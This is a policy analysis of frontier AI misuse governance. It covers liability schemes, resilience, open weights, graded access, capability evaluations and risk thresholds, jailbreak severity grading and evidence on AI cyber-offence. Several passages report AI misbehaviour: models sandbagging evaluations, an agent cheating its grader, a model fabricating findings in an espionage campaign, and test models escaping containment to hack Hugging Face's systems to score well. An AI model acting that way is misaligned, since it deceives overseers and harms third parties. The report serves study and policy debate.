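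Civil liability can put pressure on developers as well as users. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set standards and check that developers meet them. A developer could choose to submit to one of these bodies, and in return people could not sue it for damages when a customer misused its models. The bodies would compete with one another, and the government would supervise them to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

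A developer would join only if it seriously feared being sued. Once it had joined, a victim might be able to sue only the hacker, who may have no money or be impossible to identify. The scheme therefore weakens the deterrent effect of liability in exchange for better precautions, which is worthwhile only if the private bodies are strict.

### Building resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They made it their main approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argued that AI's effects on the economy would take decades. The case for resilience is also compatible with believing that AI is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.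 They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, "the most neglected component today", to become central to managing the risks.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also takes the possibility of catastrophic misuse seriously, but she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a strict effort to stop dangerous models from spreading would fail and would damage people's freedom.

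Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because making one requires enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are well known and other states can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask anyone who supports restricting open-weight models which of the further restrictions they would accept.

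Software security is Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience can work. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale that no human could match, but defenders benefited from these tools because defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The early internet was harder to secure. Teenagers could knock major websites offline, and companies responded with better patching, safer browsers and bounties for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

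For biological weapons, supporters of this approach would focus on the steps after someone has obtained the information, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. But resilience does not have to replace controls on models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers the governance of AI models as well as detecting and responding to outbreaks.

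Resilience is difficult in practice because many separate institutions have to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to install the improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this, and that restricting a company is tempting because the president can do it alone. That is a fair explanation of why governments neglect resilience, but it also weakens the case for relying on it. If the money does not arrive, attackers will have better models and the hospitals' defences will not have improved.

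### Keeping weights open

Open-weight models appeal to people who worry about who controls AI. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers could no longer use them. No one can switch off a model for a person who has downloaded its weights. That person can also study the model, adapt it and run it privately, without asking a company or government for permission.

Supporters often point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, officials argued that encryption would help criminals hide from the police. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online shopping and banking.

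The comparison with encryption shows that officials can badly underestimate the benefits of a technology they want to restrict. It is less helpful for judging the danger of AI, because AI agents can carry out crimes that encryption could only hide.

Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open-weight models probably outweighed the risks they added, but that later models could change this. He noted that developers often cannot monitor how people use these models, and that users can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. A year later, Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, so Ball's judgement about 2025 models does not settle whether a developer should publish the weights of a model like Mythos.

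### What defenders said they lost in June

The signatories of the open letter against the June order said it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. More than 100 security experts and executives had signed by 15 June, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

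The signers also wrote that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones. This makes the order look pointless, but it also makes the loss to defenders look smaller, because they could switch to the same substitutes as attackers. The signers' argument is stronger if America's adversaries have better models. They thought China's government probably had private models more capable than the public ones, in which case the order took a good tool from defenders without weakening their most dangerous opponents.

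The signers wanted the government to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks, not to stop judging models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also calls the June order a blunt tool, but proposes a permanent agency that would review the security of frontier models and could impose proportionate remedies. Someone could oppose every part of the June order and still want the government to restrict some capabilities.

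### Harms that come too fast or too large

The main objection to this position is that punishment and compensation come too late for some harms. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and an attacker who expects to die or who works for a hostile government has little reason to fear prosecution. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible possibility.

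Mistakes about open weights are also permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can withdraw the model that evening, as Anthropic did, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people. Waiting for evidence of harm is therefore much riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones, even if their abilities are identical.

Supporters of resilience can answer that a restriction delays the danger by only a few months if other developers are close behind, but those months could be very useful to someone repairing a hospital's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They regard voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could help defenders prepare, and say that limiting access to advanced models may help in the short run. But they reject relying on restrictions for long, because one breakthrough that made training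 cheaper could make all the restrictions ineffective at once.

### Graded access

Developers already use graded access as a compromise between releasing a dangerous ability to everyone and withholding it. The public gets a model with strict safeguards, and vetted users get more of the same model's abilities.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for security firms and infrastructure providers, works this way. It began with about 50 companies and had grown to around 150 organisations in 15 countries by June, according to the Ukrainian news report *Ветерани з кібербезпеки протестують проти заборони уряду США на найпотужніші моделі Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026). The government has also helped choose who gets access, most directly in late June, when the Commerce Department decided who could regain access to Mythos 5.

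OpenAI did something similar with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. In both cases ordinary customers kept most of the model's useful abilities, and some defenders got the dangerous ones before the public did.

But the vetting has to be good, because each of Glasswing's members may have many employees who could leak access or have their accounts stolen. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Vetting also favours large organisations that Anthropic and the government already know. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because the schools, small businesses and local agencies with the weakest defences need help too.

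Graded access can also concentrate power, which is one of the outcomes supporters of open models most want to avoid. Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model as capable as Mythos approved for broad release. He also thinks that keeping models from most customers could undermine the industry's finances. In a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), he argues that developers depend on the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. This objection is much weaker when the public can buy the same model with safeguards, as it could with Fable 5.

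Developers cannot offer graded access to open weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. For closed models, someone still has to decide which abilities to reserve for vetted users, so graded access depends on capability tests as much as a ban would.

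## Can tests show which capabilities are dangerous enough?

A government that wants to restrict a dangerous capability needs to know whether a model has it, how much it adds to what people can already do, and how much harm would follow. Evaluators are fairly good at finding out what a model can do. They have to run slow, expensive experiments with human participants to measure how much the model helps someone. Predicting harm also requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack and how well the targets can resist, which evaluators cannot learn by testing a model.

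The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. So two companies that both report a "cyber evaluation" may have measured different things.

### The main methods

The cheapest method is a question benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Evaluators can run it on every new model and compare the scores. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the initial idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. But a model that answers these questions well may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

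Benchmarks also lose their value if the questions leak into training data. For this reason, Gray Swan, a security company, keeps its test items private while publishing a record of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In July the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

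A test on a simulated network is closer to a real attack. Evaluators set up a group of computers with security flaws, let the model into one of them, and record how far it gets towards a goal such as stealing a database. This tests whether the model can plan and recover from mistakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models had got more than halfway through a test of this kind. The share of steps completed is a poor guide to damage, however. A model that always gets stuck at step 16 of a 30-step attack never steals anything by itself, though it might save a skilled criminal several days' work. A simulation may also lack the staff who would notice an intruder on a real network.

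A randomised uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, one with the model and the internet, the other with only the internet. If the group with the model does much better, the model is probably the reason.

Researchers usually have to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, and volunteers may give up sooner than a committed terrorist would. A trial with laboratory work can take months, by which time the developer may have released a better model. Small trials are also hard to interpret. If 8 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it, the success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to 25.5 percentage points,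 so the model may not have helped at all.

Expert red-teamers spend days or weeks trying to get something dangerous out of a model. They can follow up a surprising answer, so they find things nobody thought to put in a benchmark. OpenAI uses their work, along with laboratory studies and outside assessments, in "deep dives" that check the results of its automated tests. But what red-teamers find depends on who they are and what they look for. The outside testers who tried Fable 5 before its launch found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower one.

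Evaluators test safeguards separately from capabilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. A regulator who considers only capabilities could restrict a well-protected model and leave a slightly weaker, badly protected one on sale.

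Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When attackers sought help with chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 69 per cent of the time against Neon and 25 per cent against Astra.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on either measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests.

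Developers also look for misuse after release, which is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 hacking campaign. Monitoring provides evidence about real attackers, but only those who are caught, and only after they have started. It rarely provides evidence about users of open-weight models. It can also take a lot of computing power. When OpenAI began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent inside the company, the computing overhead was about 20 per cent, according to Constantin.

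### Why scores can mislead

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. If evaluators do it badly, the model looks safer than it is. A model may fail a hacking task because the evaluators gave it no way to run code or too little time to think, or because its developer trained it to refuse.

OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). If the company plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker could. It still treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later invent a better scaffold. A model that tested below a threshold can then cross it with no change to its weights.

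A model may also underperform during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework recommends finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. That is sensible, but evaluators need some idea of how much the model is underperforming to calculate the bound.

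Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. An agent that cannot solve a problem may trick the program that marks its answer. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Leaked answers can have the same effect, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench.

Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, evaluators cannot use it to find out whether the next model is better, even if the scores are genuine. Harder replacements, such as OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws, tend to have fewer tasks because experts need longer to prepare and check each one.

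### What ten runs can show

Suppose a rule restricts any model that completes a certain simulated attack at least half the time. Evaluators run the attack ten times and the model succeeds six times. That is above the threshold, but a model with a true success rate below half could get the same result by luck.

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate, p, at which a model would succeed six or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such tests. Its upper end is the rate at which a model would succeed six or fewer times equally rarely:

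P(6 or more successes in 10 runs) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.26

P(6 or fewer successes in 10 runs) = 0.025 when p ≈ 0.88

The interval for the model's success rate therefore runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the test cannot show whether the model passes the 50 per cent threshold.

More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. With 60 successes in 100 runs, it is about 50 to 70 per cent, and its lower end is still just below the threshold. With 120 in 200, it is about 53 to 67 per cent, entirely above the threshold. Even then, the evaluators have tested the model on only one simulated network, and it might do much worse on another.

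Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. An attacker who could run the same model 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Regulators need to decide in advance what to do about unclear results. The model in this example stays on sale if they restrict only models whose whole interval is above the line, but not if they restrict any model whose interval reaches the line. OpenAI took the cautious approach with Astra in August. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests requiring staff at a government-run AI project to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, which would leave time for more tests.

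### From a score to a threshold

OpenAI's framework shows how a developer can get from a test score to a decision:

1. It writes a threat model, a description of who might use the model to cause severe harm and how.
2. It describes in words the ability that would make this harm meaningfully more likely.
3. It chooses automated tests that approximate the ability, and sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have it.
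4. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.
5. If the model has crossed it, the group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

The group considers how good the tests were as well as the score. This is reasonable because a score can be wrong in many ways, but it means the company that wants to sell the model also interprets the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the classified US benchmark because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

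An absolute threshold, one of several kinds, is defined by something a model can do, such as writing, without human help, a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser. Evaluators can check this without knowing which other models are available. But the threshold still applies when competitors' models have the same ability.

A relative threshold compares the model with the tools people already have, so it changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic uses one in Fable 5's classifiers. It wants to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. In principle it would allow the model to find the rest, but its safety margin still blocks many of them.

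The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls it an open question. Suppose a rule forbids any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points or more over the best existing model. If ten successive models each raise it by one point, every release is legal, but the attacker's chance rises by ten points in total. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed 2021 baseline in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

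### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Regulators could also start from the amount of harm they are willing to accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls a limit of this kind a risk threshold, because it sets the unacceptable likelihood or severity of an outcome in numbers. A simple risk model is:

added harm per year = number of attackers × change in chance of success × harm per success

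Take an invented example. Each year 50 criminal groups try to shut down a regional power grid. Each has a 1 per cent chance of success without the model and 3 per cent with it, and a successful attack costs $2 billion. The model adds:

50 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $2 billion = $2 billion a year

If the government will accept no more than $500 million of added harm a year, it can work backwards to find the largest acceptable change in the chance of success:

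$500 million ÷ (50 × $2 billion) = 0.005

The threshold is therefore half a percentage point. A model crosses it by raising a group's chance of success from 1 per cent to more than 1.5 per cent.

This is much more precise than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but evaluators would struggle to measure it. An uplift trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

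The other numbers are just as uncertain. With 10 attackers the added harm is $400 million, which is acceptable, and with 200 it is $8 billion. More groups might also try an attack if a model could help them. If the number of attackers doubled to 100, expected harm would rise from $1 billion to $6 billion a year, so the model would add $5 billion instead of $2 billion.

The calculation still helps identify which facts matter. If safeguards kept 45 of the original 50 groups from getting any help, the added harm would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. That is below the $500 million limit, so the government could allow the model even though its underlying ability had not changed. Choosing the limit is a political decision that evaluators cannot make.

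### How developers word their thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. The table summarises the thresholds in three of these policies, all from 2025: version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
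|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for a novice making a known threat. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one, or the model can make one without human intervention | Significant help for people with basic technical training; at a higher level, substantial help for state weapons programmes | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
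| Cyber-offence | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | No formal threshold; the company keeps the ability under investigation | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher; at a higher level, two years of progress in one | Speeds up AI progress substantially; at a higher level, replaces any Google team working on improving AI |
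| Manipulation | None | None | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |

Most entries describe a level of help without giving a number. Google DeepMind comes closest to the expected-harm calculation, but it does not define "severe scale" with a number. The clearest numbers are for AI research, probably because developers have records of how fast they made progress in the past. Nobody has a comparable record of how often novices succeed in making biological weapons.

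There are good reasons to leave out a test score, because benchmarks saturate and a score means little unless evaluators specify the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk, yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) accepts that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be hard.

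But vague wording also lets a company decide that its latest model falls just short of a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises developers' updated frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also objects to changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the one in the table. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse noted that xAI, the developer of Grok, had specified which benchmarks it would use but not what scores would make it act.

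A developer could keep the verbal definition and publish the current tests and indicative scores beside it, with a date for reviewing them. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had changed the threshold after getting a result it disliked.

### Grading jailbreaks

The June order showed that Anthropic and the government also had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute the severity of what it reports and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

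After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
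- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A jailbreak that exposes only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took a specialist months to find may get zero.

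The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have produced a large gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would score zero.

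On this scale the Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0, at least on Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could reproduce the results. An official might object that the researchers tried the technique only on easy problems. The draft scale is weak here because assessors stop once they score capability gain as zero, without considering how many other tasks the technique might work on. They would need to try it on harder problems before giving a zero.

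In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating AI jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and says the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Competing developers are more likely to use the same scale because an industry body backs it. Governments would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model.

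### Comparing one danger with another

Tests are most useful for ranking models on a single ability and for noticing when that ability improves. If evaluators give two models the same tasks, the same tools and enough attempts, they can be fairly confident about which is better at writing exploits. They can also run the same test on each new version and detect a jump in ability before customers do. Evaluators can do both without knowing what a particular score means for the model's effects in the real world.

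A regulator choosing which capabilities to restrict has to compare hacking with persuasion, and no existing test does that. Evaluators usually measure the two separately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, treat cyber-offence and persuasion as two of five dimensions of risk. If a model breaks into 40 per cent of test machines and changes the opinions of 8 per cent of the people in an experiment, it doesn't follow that its hacking is five times as dangerous as its persuasion.

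To compare the results of a hacking test and a persuasion test, the regulator would have to convert both into estimates of harm. For hacking, that means estimating the number of attackers and the damage a successful attack does. For persuasion, it means estimating how long people's new opinions last, whether people act on them and how bad those actions are. How bad the actions are is partly a political judgement.

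Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, try to bring such dangers under one definition. They would count an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it is immediately capable of causing such harm. They want regulators to measure these effects with live benchmarks, which evaluators keep updating, instead of relying on training compute. Updating the benchmarks would help with saturation. Measuring effects would also cover small military systems that a scheme limited to frontier models would miss, such as the models with only millions of parameters that Ukraine's forces use in the field. But the definition gives no way to compare the severity of different kinds of harm, such as psychological harm and a power cut.

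Decisions about what belongs on the list therefore rest on judgements made before testing begins. A higher score on a persuasion test, for example, would not have kept persuasion on OpenAI's list.

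## Does AI cyber capability help attackers more than defenders?

Cyber-offence is the easiest of the candidate capabilities to measure, and the only one that counts towards the US threshold for a covered frontier model. But a high score on a hacking test doesn't show that attackers gain more than defenders. Both can use the same model to look for flaws, so who gains more depends largely on how quickly attackers can exploit those flaws and defenders can fix them.

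### The steps of an intrusion

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report, divides an attack on a company's network into seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder gathers information about the target.
2. Initial access: the intruder gets into the network for the first time.
3. Foothold: the intruder makes that access stable, so that it lasts.
4. Credential access: the intruder obtains passwords or similar secrets.
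5. Privilege escalation: the intruder gains higher-level rights, such as an administrator's.
6. Lateral movement: the intruder reaches other machines.
7. Objective: the intruder gets what they came for, typically control of the whole network.

A defender can stop the attack at any of these steps, so a model that does one step well but fails at the next is of limited use on its own. AISI therefore tests models on whole simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, as well as on "capture the flag" challenges. These challenges measure single skills by asking a model to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden item.

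### How far models get in tests

In March 2026 no public model could finish the simulated attack on a company that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described, but the best one completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse when they had to work out how a program worked without its source code or manage several processes at once.

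Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview eight days after the NCSC published those results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tested the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

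The network in The Last Ones was an easy target because no staff were watching for intruders, it had few of the defensive tools that companies normally use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that nobody yet knew how it would do against a well-defended one.

AISI then tested a newer version of the model, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and built a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI reports the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) gives the number of runs on Zero Energy in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

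| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

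Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the older one at The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. For a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate on that network starts at 74 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time there, though it is also a capable model and nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder.

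AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, without planting a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

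*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the break-in. Its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had disabled a Windows security feature for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped some of the intended work.

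AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. They might help more than the results suggest, since a person could steer a model away from dead ends, or less, if a skilled attacker could already do most of the work without them.

Tests on real products produced less dramatic results for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was almost no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. It scored 52 per cent on a separate set of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.

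AISI has also tried to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so AISI needs longer tasks to measure how fast the best models are improving now.

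### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, found good evidence for one of these claims and mixed evidence for the other.

Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

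Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws companies had recorded. Across 21 notable organisations, the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more spending on the search. Anthropic had offered the members of Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

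The members' own reports are very positive. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, were less impressed. They had reportedly used several AI tools already, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This would be expected if earlier models had already found most of the flaws, though curl is an unusually hard case.

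The evidence on finding flaws has become stronger since Epoch AI's review came out in June. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same challenges, and GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed. One was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker run commands on the server. This is a fairer comparison than counting recorded flaws before and after a release, because those counts can also rise when more searching is done.

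Attackers need exploits, but defenders also benefit from a model that can write them. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves maintainers from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of Mythos Preview's main practical advantages. Restricting exploit-writing but not flaw-finding would still let defenders learn what to fix, but they would lose this way of confirming flaws. Giving vetted defenders access to exploit-writing is therefore better than withholding it from everyone.

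### What has happened outside the laboratory

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that remains the best-documented case of people using a model for most of an attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published two months later, reports that the model carried out reconnaissance, exploited flaws, collected credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, while the operators stepped in at only a few decision points.

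Only a few of the roughly thirty attacks succeeded, and people had to check the model's work because it sometimes overstated its findings or made them up. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software. The campaign was novel because a few people could attack so many targets at once, which is a reason to worry about cheaper and more reliable models.

The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 involved more capable models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. They were looking for information that would help them do well on the test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

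Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed this on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident is therefore also a case of successful defence. Hugging Face responded using a Chinese model running on its own machines, so no American company could have switched it off.

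Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", arguing that the models were following OpenAI's instructions and that the company had failed to enforce any limits. This is a persuasive account of who was responsible, but it doesn't make the models' ability less impressive, because they got into a real company's systems, which nobody had prepared for a test. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations over the summer, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of these intrusions used basic means, such as exposed credentials.

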